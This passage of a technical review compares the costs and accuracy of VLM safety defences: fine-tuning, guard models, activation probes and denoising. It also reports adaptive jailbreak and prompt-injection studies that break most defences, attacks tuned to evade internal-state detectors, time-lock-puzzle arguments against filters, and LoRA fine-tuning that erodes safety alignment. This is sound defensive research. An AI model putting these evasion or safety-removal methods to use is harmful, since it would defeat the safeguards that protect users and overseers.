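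Developers have to repeat safety fine-tuning for every model. Ding and colleagues had to run a separate job for each of their four VLMs. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned four small VLMs on VLGuard, each within two hours on two A40 GPUs. They skipped InstructBLIP because it had no official fine-tuning scripts, so missing scripts can be a bigger obstacle than GPU time.

More thorough training takes more computing time. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a method that adds a safety module to LLaVA-1.5 7B and trains in two stages on eight A100 GPUs. The first stage takes about an hour, and the second takes about eight because it needs more harmless examples to preserve the model's general ability. The total is about 72 GPU-hours, compared with at most four for each VLGuard run. SafeMLLM, the adversarial training method from Yin and colleagues, needs about 2.7 hours for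 its 250 cycles on LLaVA-1.5 13B. The version that optimises real images would need more than 18 hours.

All of these models are small, and training one with hundreds of billions of parameters on the same number of examples would take far more computing. The GPU cost also doesn't include any ability the model loses. Most developers would mind a drop like Qwen2-VL's 17 points on multi-image questions much more than a few hours of computing.

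### What guards and filters add to each request

A fine-tuned model does the same amount of computing per token as it did before fine-tuning. The safety module in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* adds negligible computing to each request, because most of the computing goes into generating text.

Input preprocessing can take very little computing or a great deal. A safety prompt adds only a few tokens for the model to read. In Weng and colleagues' setup, CIDER puts every image through 350 denoising steps. JailGuard has the VLM answer several altered copies of each input, so with four copies the VLM generates four extra answers even if the request is harmless.

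For a guard model, the delay depends mostly on how much text it writes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) timed two guards on one RTX A6000 GPU. The 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL, which writes out its reasoning, produced about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.12 seconds. Na's own 2-billion-parameter guard, ResponseGuard, writes no text and took 67.6 milliseconds, about 1/150 as long, plus another 88 milliseconds if there was an image.

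Reasoning can raise computing cost much less than it raises delay. *GuardReasoner* (2025), on the text-only predecessor of GuardReasoner-VL, reports 35.77 milliseconds per query on an H100 GPU, compared with 13.87 for a similar guard trained without reasoning. The reasoning guard wrote 260 tokens per query, which would mean more than 7,000 tokens a second if it handled one query at a time, so the 35.77 milliseconds must be an average over many queries processed together. Batching lowers the provider's bill, but each user still waits while the guard writes its reasoning. The factor of 150 is therefore a fair guide to the delay for a single user, but on a busy server reasoning may only double or triple the computing cost.

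Guards also take time to train, and training with reasoning took 40% to 50% longer in the same experiment. But a developer can use one guard to protect several models without training it again.

### When training becomes cheaper than a guard

The VLGuard runs give a rough break-even point. Two GPUs running for two hours use at most 2 × 2 × 3,600 = 14,400 GPU-seconds. If a guard takes 50 milliseconds per request, it uses the same amount after 14,400 / 0.05 = 288,000 requests. The next table replaces the assumed 50 milliseconds with the times that Na measured:

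| Guard | GPU time per request | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed guard | 0.050 s | 288,000 requests |
| ResponseGuard, text only | 0.068 s | 213,000 requests |
| ResponseGuard, with an image | 0.156 s | 92,500 requests |
| ResponseGuard, with an image, checking both request and answer | 0.311 s | 46,300 requests |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 10.12 s | 1,400 requests |

A service that receives a million image requests a day would reach 92,500 in just over two hours. It would take less than two days to break even with the more thorough training method, which uses 72 GPU-hours.

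This calculation favours training in some ways. It leaves out the cost of data, failed runs, safety tests and staff, and it assumes the provider never changes the model. It also assumes the guard handles one request at a time, although batching would lower its cost. The training cost comes from small models. A larger VLM costs more to fine-tune, while ResponseGuard costs the same whichever model it protects.

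However, the calculation leaves out the computing needed to train the guard and the memory it occupies continuously. It also treats the two defences as interchangeable, although they stop different attacks and make different mistakes.

For many providers, the break-even point won't determine which defence they choose. Checking a million image requests with ResponseGuard takes about 43 GPU-hours, so two GPUs could check that many in a day. That is a small expense for a company that already runs a VLM at this scale.

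### Stopping an answer midway

ResponseGuard is fast because it classifies the whole exchange in a single pass. A small VLM turns the request, the answer and any image into one list of numbers. The guard compares this list with six reference lists that it learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content, and calculates the probability that the answer is harmful:

p = σ(z_harm − z_safe)

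Here z_harm and z_safe measure how closely the exchange matches each group, and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Na trained the guard on the same 123,000 examples as GuardReasoner-VL, but without the written reasoning. The F1 scores were close:

| Test | ResponseGuard 2B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, overall | 77.31% | 76.56% |
| Answers, text only | 79.71% | 78.83% |
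| Answers, with images | 71.60% | 71.19% |
| Requests, overall | 75.91% | 78.71% |
| Requests, text only | 77.76% | 78.74% |
| Requests, SPA-VL images | 82.41% | 86.47% |
| Requests, harmful images | 65.52% | 70.93% |

ResponseGuard's lead on answers is too small to show that it is more accurate, particularly as a version of GuardReasoner-VL trained to write less scored 77.14%. The lead does suggest that reasoning adds little when the harm is already in the answer's text. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL write its reasoning several times for the same input, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

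On requests, ResponseGuard scored 2.8 points lower than the reasoning guard, mostly because of the two tests with images. Na suspects that the vision encoder is the cause, since neither guard has an encoder adapted to the task. That could explain why both guards do poorly on some images, but not why the reasoning guard does better on them. The two guards started from different models, so the gap could be due to the reasoning, the encoder or something else.

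Speed matters most when users see an answer as the VLM writes it. If a guard checks only complete answers, the provider must either hold back the whole answer until the check is done or let users read any harmful text before the guard can act. ResponseGuard runs each time the VLM finishes a sentence. It checks the request, the image and the answer so far, and stops the VLM if the probability of harm reaches the threshold. A reasoning guard that needs ten seconds per verdict would make the user wait after every sentence if it ran this often.

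In Na's test, with a threshold of 0.5, this method interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they were complete and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. In half the cases, it stopped the answer within the first 7%. But it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which would make most services unusable. Na chose this threshold to catch harm early and suggests a stricter one for normal use.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, because the guard can make a mistake at each sentence. A guard with an independent 3% chance of wrongly stopping the answer at each sentence would interrupt about 26% of harmless ten-sentence answers. The checks for a ten-sentence answer about an image also take about 1.6 seconds of computing time in total, which lowers the break-even point to about 9,250 requests unless the system reuses its work on the image.

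### Reading the model's internal states

An activation probe can be even cheaper because it uses calculations that the VLM makes anyway. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) present a version that needs no training. They collected 20 words and word fragments that tend to appear when a model refuses, such as "sorry" and "illegal". A language model chooses its next word by turning its last internal state into a score for every word it knows, and researchers can do the same with the states at earlier layers. HiddenDetect measures how strongly each layer's scores favour the refusal words:

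F_l = cos(h_l, r)

Here h_l contains the word scores at layer l, and r is 1 for each refusal word and 0 for all others. To find the most useful layers, the researchers compared six harmful prompts with six harmless ones. Before the VLM writes anything, HiddenDetect combines F_l across those layers and flags the request if the result exceeds a threshold.

Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect averaged 0.922 across four tests, compared with 0.755 for JailGuard and 0.750 for CIDER. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CIDER, which looks for optimised pixels, while the image tests used written text and illustrations. The harmless image requests came from MM-Vet, whose questions look quite unlike the attacks. HiddenDetect's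 AUROC was lower, at 0.868, on XSTest, a text test in which many harmless requests contain alarming words.

Alibaba's PGuard uses a trained probe to read the VLM's internal states at three layers (Lin, Wu and colleagues, *PGuard*, 2026). The probe gives each layer a weight that depends on the token, then estimates the risk in 29 categories of harm. It can check the request and then the response as the VLM writes it. The simplest version judges each token by itself, while two others keep a running summary of earlier tokens. Training the probe doesn't change the VLM's weights.

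On the VLM Qwen3.5-122B, the simplest version of the probe and one of the versions with a running summary reduced the number of tokens the server produced per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. The losses were 2.4% to 4.6% before Lin and colleagues did considerable engineering to adapt the probe to the serving software. Running a second large model as a guard raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unprotected model. The increase would be much smaller for a 2-billion-parameter guard beside a 122-billion-parameter VLM.

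PGuard's best average F1 on requests with images was 0.741 on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.638 for HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.474 for Llama Guard 4. The serving figures come from a larger model, where PGuard scored higher, with 0.802 for the version with the running summary and 0.798 for the simplest one. On that model, PGuard therefore had both low overhead and good accuracy.

All these results come from PGuard's developers, who trained it on part of SPA-VL, one of the eight image tests. Without SPA-VL, PGuard still leads Llama Guard 4, averaging 0.732 against 0.465. A bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues left GuardReasoner-VL out of the image tests, although Zhu and colleagues had found it much more accurate than Llama Guard 4. On HoliSafe, which both teams used, PGuard scored 0.711 on the 9B model, while Zhu and colleagues measured 0.744 for GuardReasoner-VL 7B. PGuard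 also scored lower than HiddenDetect on FigStep, with 0.857 against 0.927. The results are therefore strong evidence that probes need little computing, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate than the best separate guards.

Probes count as external safeguards because they leave the VLM's weights unchanged, and the provider can switch them off. Like safety training, though, each probe works with only one model. PGuard needs new layers and new training for each VLM, even within the same model family, whereas a separate guard can protect a new VLM immediately. A developer who fine-tunes the VLM may also have to retrain the probe, because fine-tuning changes the internal states the probe reads.

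A probe also depends on what the VLM has already learned. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, so it has less to find in a model with little safety training. Jiang and colleagues found that these signs were weaker and peaked at later layers when a jailbreak used an image. PGuard learns from a wider range of signals, but it too can't detect a request that doesn't produce a recognisable pattern inside the VLM.

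### Wrongly blocked requests

Even a guard with fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3 Vision would block mostly harmless requests if only 1,000 in a million were harmful. If it caught 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is:

precision = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

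Here r is the guard's recall, f is its false positive rate, and h is the share of all requests that are harmful. With these numbers, precision is 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve blocked requests are harmless.

When harm is this rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate f than on r. A guard that caught every harmful request but also flagged 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 9.1%. Reducing f to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%, even if the guard caught only 90% of harmful requests.

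The false positive rate depends heavily on what users ask. Lin and colleagues ran the PGuard probe on several kinds of harmless requests. The version that scored 0.741 flagged 0.11% of ordinary requests with images, 3.76% of requests from two collections of everyday text, and 13.63% of requests from two tests made to provoke false alarms. The 3.76% figure may be too high, because most of those alarms came from real chatbot conversations, some of which could actually be harmful.

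If safety training makes a VLM refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests, 9,990 more of the million requests go unanswered, just as with the guard. No filter records these refusals, so the provider may not notice them unless it searches the model's answers.

Ding and colleagues measured how often InternVL2.5 refused requests in MOSSBench. At those rates, if 2% of the service's harmless requests looked as alarming as the ones in that test, the model would wrongly refuse about 1,100 of them without safety training, 4,100 with MIRage and 17,400 with VLGuard. The 2% is an assumption, but depending on the training data, a safety-trained model could wrongly refuse more harmless requests than a guard with a 1% false positive rate would block.

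When a trained model wrongly refuses a request, its reply can be more useful than a filter's block. A model trained on answers that give reasons may explain its concern and help with the safe part of the request, whereas a simple filter usually returns a fixed message.

### Thresholds and trained refusals

A provider can immediately reduce false alarms by raising the guard's score threshold. It can predict the effect by applying the new threshold to scores from past traffic.

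Lin and colleagues set separate thresholds for each category of harm, for requests and answers, and for inputs with and without images. For the version that scored 0.741, thresholds ranged from 10% to 74% for text requests, but most were 10% for requests with images. Separate thresholds would let a medical service raise the one for drug-related questions without weakening its checks for weapons.

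A trained refusal has no threshold to adjust, so to make the model refuse less, a developer has to change the training examples, train again and repeat the tests. Ding and colleagues did this when they replaced VLGuard's short refusals with reasoned answers. InternVL2.5 then refused fewer safe requests but missed more unsafe ones. Raising a guard's threshold has much the same effect without new training data or another training run. A safety prompt can also adjust how readily a model refuses, but less predictably than a threshold.

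Changing the threshold doesn't make a guard better at recognising harm, and it helps only if the guard's scores vary enough. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were very close to zero or one, so changing the threshold had little effect on most decisions. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. ResponseGuard's scores are more spread out and match its accuracy fairly well, but Na does not report its recall at the 1% limit.

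A provider can also send flagged cases to a slower guard instead of blocking them. PGuard flagged 0.215% of a set of ordinary text answers, and a second guard that reasons about each flagged case reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. Even if every review took ten seconds, this would add only about 22 milliseconds of computing per answer on average. The second guard can clear harmless answers that PGuard flagged by mistake, but it cannot catch harmful ones that PGuard missed.

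## Whether layers add up against an attacker who adapts

A second layer is most useful when it stops the attacks that the first misses. Attackers who adapt look for inputs that get past both, and in the hardest tests so far they have broken most of the trained defences and filters they attacked. Two layers can still do much better than one if getting past the first makes it harder to get past the second, or if the attacker gets only a few tries.

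### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a guard misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it complies with 20%. An attack succeeds only if both fail:

P(success) = P(guard misses) × P(model complies, given that the guard misses)

If the two failures are independent, the model complies with 20% of the attacks the guard misses, so 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all attacks succeed. But the model may also be worse at refusing the attacks that the guard misses. If it complies with 80% of them, 8% of all attacks succeed. If it complies with all of them, 10% succeed, and the model's own refusals add no protection beyond the guard's.

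A developer therefore can't work out the combined rate from separate tests of the guard and the model, and has to run the same attacks through the whole system.

False alarms also add up. If the guard blocks 1% of harmless requests and the model refuses 2%, together they can reject up to 3%. PGuard's two-tier design avoids this by blocking only when both guards agree, but it misses more attacks as a result.

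### Repeated tries

Few determined attackers stop after one attempt. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. At 8% per try, it is 98%. Real tries aren't independent, so the probability can be lower if the attacker repeats failed ideas or higher if they learn from each refusal.

The provider of a hosted model can limit the number of tries. Five tries at 2% succeed only 10% of the time. A ban can do better still. Suppose the provider closes an account after three blocked requests, and the guard blocks 90% of attacks as before. The attacker fails if three blocks come before the first success:

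P(success before the ban) = 1 − (0.90 / 0.92)³ ≈ 6%

The 0.92 is the 90% of tries that the guard blocks plus the 2% that succeed. In the other 8%, the guard misses the attack but the model refuses, so those tries don't count towards the ban. An attacker with ten accounts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, so the ban works only if new accounts are hard to get.

The guard's false alarms make such a strict rule impractical. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, a user who sends 300 of them has a 58% chance of being blocked at least three times. A provider would have to compare the number of blocks with the user's total requests, or have someone review the blocks before closing the account.

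None of this is possible with an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads it can try attacks as often as their hardware allows, and nobody else sees the failed ones. They can also use it to prepare an attack on a hosted service that runs the same model.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for text models. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it to that defence and gave it a large computing budget. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

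Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email.

| Defence | Approach | Threat tested | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | training | jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | training | prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | prompt injection | 96% |
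| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter | prompt injection | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | filter | prompt injection | 71% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | added prompt | prompt injection | above 95% each |
| RPO | added prompt | jailbreak | 96–98% |
| MELON | hidden test | prompt injection | 76–95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden test. The attackers bypassed it every time.

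The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. On one benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, the rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the two added prompts.

Neither training nor filtering clearly held up better. PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate, but at 71% it would still be far too high for most uses. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure.

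The study did not test the best trained defences or the best filters. Its trained defences learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image classifiers, that only training which optimises attacks inside the training loop gives meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack it used. SafeMLLM and ProEAT, which the study left out, train in this way. The filters it tested had to spot injected instructions, many of which looked like ordinary office procedure. A guard that checks a finished answer for weapon-making instructions has an easier task.

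The attacks also got past several similar guardrails used together. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attackers.

The results are harder to apply to a service with rate limits, because the researchers tested whether each defence would break, not how much effort it would take. The automated attacks on filters could also see the filter's confidence score, which a provider can hide. But hiding information may not help much. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded every time with limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

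### A trained defence that did better

Many jailbreaks restate a harmful request in an innocent form, for example as a lesson plan. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained models to process the disguised request as they would the plain one. In simplified notation, Activation Consistency Training (ACT) minimises:

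L = Σ ‖ h(disguised) − h₀(plain) ‖²

Here h is an internal state of the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding state of the original model. The sum covers every layer and roughly the last six tokens before the model starts to reason. Those tokens are standard markers, the same in both versions of the request. If the original model would refuse the plain request, the trained model should refuse the disguised one too.

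Each model trained on about 100 such pairs and 100 harmless requests. For comparison, Shah and colleagues used the same pairs for an older method, BCT, which trains the model to reproduce the full reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain request.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any try succeeded. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 55% of the requests.

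| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT | Change in MMLU score with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | −2.7 |

These are far better results than Circuit Breakers' 100%, but the three models that ACT protected best also lost the most on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the models now refuse more harmless requests.

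ACT seems to work better than BCT because the decision to refuse comes before the reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning in favor of compliance. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT lost its effect on most models. On Qwen3-8B, ACT refused all 82 test requests even when the response already began with the first sentence of a harmful answer. At least in this test, ACT avoided the shallow alignment that critics of safety training describe.

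The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model that practised on only 15 requests, was weaker than those in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while a fixed set of older jailbreaks had a success rate of 51%, so it missed some weaknesses. Shah and colleagues also warn that ACT might not stop an attacker who has the model's weights.

ACT did much worse against prompt injection. Fixed injections succeeded less than 3% of the time on Qwen3-8B, but an adaptive attacker with eight tries succeeded in 59% of cases on that model and 96% on Gemma-4-E4B.

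### When an attack has to defeat a detector as well

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports adaptive attacks on four detectors that read a text model's internal signals. One was HiddenDetect, the training-free probe that looks for signs of refusal. The attacker knew the detector and had full access to the model, and each attack had to get a harmful answer and avoid detection at the same time. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary requests.

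| Detector | Standard attack, Llama 2 7B | Adaptive attack, Llama 2 7B | Adaptive attack, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The attacks that evaded the first four detectors still worked on the models, with success rates of 57% to 81% on Llama 2 and 81% to 92% on Vicuna. Having to evade a detector as well barely reduced the attacker's success, so these detectors added almost no protection beyond the models' own refusals.

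MTK, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, compares each request with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer of the model, it ranks the references by how close their internal states are to the request's and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Harmless requests tend to stay close to the harmless references throughout, whereas jailbreaks tend to start near the harmful references and drift towards the harmless ones. MTK flags requests whose pattern of ranks across the layers looks unusual.

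A second layer can help even against an attacker who knows about it, because changing an attack to evade the detector can make it less effective against the model. This happened with MTK in one series of attacks on Llama 2. As the researchers gradually gave evasion more weight, MTK's detection rate fell from 80% to 29%, but the attack's success rate against the model also fell, from 62% to 21%. The estimated share of attacks that both evaded MTK and succeeded against the model was 12% at the start and 15% at the end.

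Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of attacks that get past both the model and MTK by multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes they are independent. For their main attack on Llama 2, the model complied 72% of the time and MTK missed 24%, which gives 17%. If the model complied with every attack that MTK missed, the true figure would be 24%.

MTK's advantage may also shrink when other people attack it. Its ranking step has no gradient, so an attacker can't optimise against it directly, and Zhang and colleagues had to use approximations. But several of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues used don't need gradients, because they search over wordings instead.

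### Adaptive tests with images

All these adaptive attacks were on text. Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK on two VLMs, but only with fixed attacks. On LLaVA-1.6, MTK and HiddenDetect performed almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.928, although an adaptive text attack had reduced one to 0% detection and left the other at 85%. High scores on fixed image attacks are therefore little help in predicting which detector would withstand an attacker who knows it.

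Some of the earlier results do come from image attacks aimed at a particular defence, including those by Lu and colleagues on ProEAT and by Chi and colleagues on Llama Guard 3 Vision.

A system that used Llama Guard to check both requests and answers could plausibly stop nearly 99% of fixed attacks but only 85% of those using images optimised to fool the guard. If the two checks failed independently, the optimised images would raise the share of attacks passing both from 0.21 × 0.06 = 1.3% to 0.70 × 0.22 = 15%. The real figure could be lower, because one image would have to fool both checks, or higher, if the same images tend to fool both. The VLM would also have to comply for an attack to succeed.

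### What theory says about filters

Better guards might narrow these gaps, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an efficient filter does not always exist. They start from a source of varied harmless prompts, which the filter must let through. Their main theorem shows that there can be a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

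The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for locking a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing, with no shortcuts. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to open but a faster filter does not, so the filter can't detect that there is a request.

The paper has related results for other filters:

| What the filter does | How much computing it may use | What the proof assumes |
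|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | much less than the model | time-lock puzzles exist |
| Checks prompts | any practical amount | standard encryption tools exist, and the model cooperates with the attacker through a key |
| Checks answers | more than the model, within practical limits | time-lock puzzles exist, and harm is hard to recognise |
| Rewrites prompts | a limited amount | watermarks exist that survive the filter's edits |

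Each theorem proves only that some model defeats every such filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but a particular guard may still work well for a particular VLM.

The condition on answers matters most in practice. Ball and colleagues point out that an answer filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon are much easier to recognise, so the theorem gives little reason to abandon answer checks for ordinary jailbreaks.

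The theorem on fast prompt filters is closer to real systems, since most providers want a guard that uses much less compute than the model. MML, the attack that encodes a request for the model to decode, has a similar structure to the attack in the theorem. But QGuard almost eliminated MML by checking requests, so current encodings are much easier to see through than a time-lock puzzle. The theorem would not apply if the guard were as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues argue that the provider could then simply use the guard as the model.

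These theorems don't limit what training can achieve, because a model that has solved the puzzle can read the request and could, in principle, refuse it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. They don't prove that training can achieve this, and the attack success rates against trained defences give reason to doubt it. The main theorem also doesn't clearly apply to activation probes, because it assumes a filter without full access to the model's internals.

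### Denoising combined with training on noise

Most layered defences combine methods that different people designed separately. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, instead designed an input filter and a fine-tuning method to compensate for each other's weaknesses, specifically against images with optimised pixels.

They first found that even unoptimised random noise weakens safety behaviour. They added Gaussian noise (small random changes that follow a bell curve) to an ordinary image and gave it to three VLMs along with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. An attack counted as successful if software rated the answer as toxic. The noise raised the success rate from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4 13B, from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2 8B and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5 7B.

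This matters for denoising because a denoiser may leave some noise behind. Wang and colleagues used DiffPure, which adds a little noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a cleaner version. With light settings, DiffPure removed the optimised pattern but left an error much like Gaussian noise. On MiniGPT-4, denoising lowered the rates for three strengths of attack from between 54% and 67% to about 45%, almost exactly the rate for random noise.

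The fine-tuning is meant to handle what remains. The dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 4,467 general examples and 2,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard. The others are text requests, half of them paired with an unrelated photograph because an attacker's image often has nothing to do with the question. During training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to 70% of the images. They updated the vision encoder and, on MiniGPT-4, the projector as well. This took about three hours on one A100 GPU.

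They call the full system DiffPure-VLM. On MiniGPT-4 13B, with pixel changes of up to 32 out of 255, the attack success rates were:

| | Without denoising | With light denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuned on Robust-VLGuard | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning alone lowered the rate by 6 points and denoising alone by 14, but together they lowered it by 46. If each had cut the rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 41%. The combination probably works better because the denoiser breaks up the optimised pattern that otherwise overrides the safety training. The fine-tuned model then does about as well as it does on a clean image (16.0%). Long and colleagues' mix of fine-tuning and demonstrations also blocked more than expected from the effect of each alone.

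The need for training on noise is less clear. On LLaVA-1.5, denoising lowered the attack success rate from 62.5% to 43.9% for the model fine-tuned on Robust-VLGuard, and from 70.4% to 51.1% for one fine-tuned on the original VLGuard. The two drops are nearly equal, and both models ended within one percentage point of their rates on clean images. LLaVA-1.5 was already not very sensitive to noise, so it had little to gain from training on it. MiniGPT-4 was more sensitive, and fine-tuning almost removed the effect of noise, with attack success rates of 16.0% on a clean image and 16.5% on a noisy one.

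Larger pixel changes need more denoising. With changes of up to 64 out of 255, the rate for the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 was 30.3% after light denoising and 10.6% after twice as many steps. On InternVL2, doubling the steps lowered the rate from 40.9% to 35.7%, still above the 29.9% for a clean image.

Fine-tuning lowered MM-Vet scores by 3.7 points for InternVL2 and 2.7 points for LLaVA-1.5, but did not lower MiniGPT-4's. The denoiser may have a larger effect on some users because it shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels before the system enlarges it. This would probably make small print on a scanned document unreadable but leave the large letters of a FigStep image legible, as with CIDER's denoiser.

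Wang and colleagues did not optimise an attack against the denoiser and the fine-tuned model together. An attacker with copies of both could search for a pattern that survives denoising. Results for text defences suggest that this would raise the success rate, perhaps by a lot. A provider that hosts the model can make such an attack harder by keeping the denoiser's settings private.

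## Experiments on removing safety from open-weight models

Safety training comes with every copy of an open-weight model, but a guard works only if the person who downloads the model chooses to run it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about defences applied during or after fine-tuning. These require control over the fine-tuning, which a developer gives up by releasing the weights. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies to fix mistakes.

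However, users can also change the weights. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal states that weakens its safety behaviour, whether deliberate or accidental. Someone who wants harmful answers will remove any protection they can, while a company that fine-tunes the model on its own documents may weaken its refusals by accident. Other users run the model unchanged.

### A VLM fine-tuned on racist answers

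Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned the open-weight VLM Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a leading question and an answer full of racial stereotypes. They then tested the model on 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 general questions in text. The model answered each question three times, and another AI model gave the worst answer a misalignment score from 0 (no problem) to 100 (extreme harm).

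Gemma's average on the image questions rose from 1.37 to 70.71 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model averaged 41.19 on the text questions. Neither set of questions was related to the training topic. Researchers call this spread from a narrow topic to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

Gulati and Raval used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

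W′ = W + BA

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scores above are for rank 128. At rank 8, the model still scored 39.12 on image questions but only 1.19 on text questions, so a developer who tested it with text alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

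Harmful examples also did damage when they were a small part of the data. With 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples, the image score was 39.12, with the same score and margin of error as for rank 8 with entirely harmful data. Two different experiments would rarely agree so closely, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake.

Repairs worked only partly. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated topic lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. Steering, which subtracted the average difference between the damaged and original models' internal states, was also tried. Its best result was 50.36, but this depended on the layer, and steering at the same strength at another layer left the score at 69.09.

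These scores probably overstate the harm. The judge had instructions to pick the higher range when in doubt and to treat a wrong description of a picture as a possible sign of misalignment. One answer, which described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, scored 95. The scores may therefore partly reflect that the fine-tuned model became worse at describing pictures. The test questions were also harmless, so the scores don't measure how often the model would refuse a harmful request. All the results come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

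### Why a small change can undo so much

Gulati and Raval looked for the damage in the fine-tuned model's internal states. They broke the states down into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much of the variation each one accounts for. The share covered by the first k components is:

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

Each σ² measures the variation along one direction, and n is the total number of directions. Ten components accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. In the vision encoder, fewer than five accounted for most of it.

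If harmful behaviour depends on so few directions, fine-tuning needs to shift only those. A few hundred examples and a low-rank change could do that without altering most of the model's knowledge and fluency. This would explain why a model can lose its safety long before it loses its abilities. However, the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned model's states rather than how they differ from the original model's. A model's states may vary mostly along a few directions anyway, so the result doesn't show that misalignment in particular is confined to a few directions.

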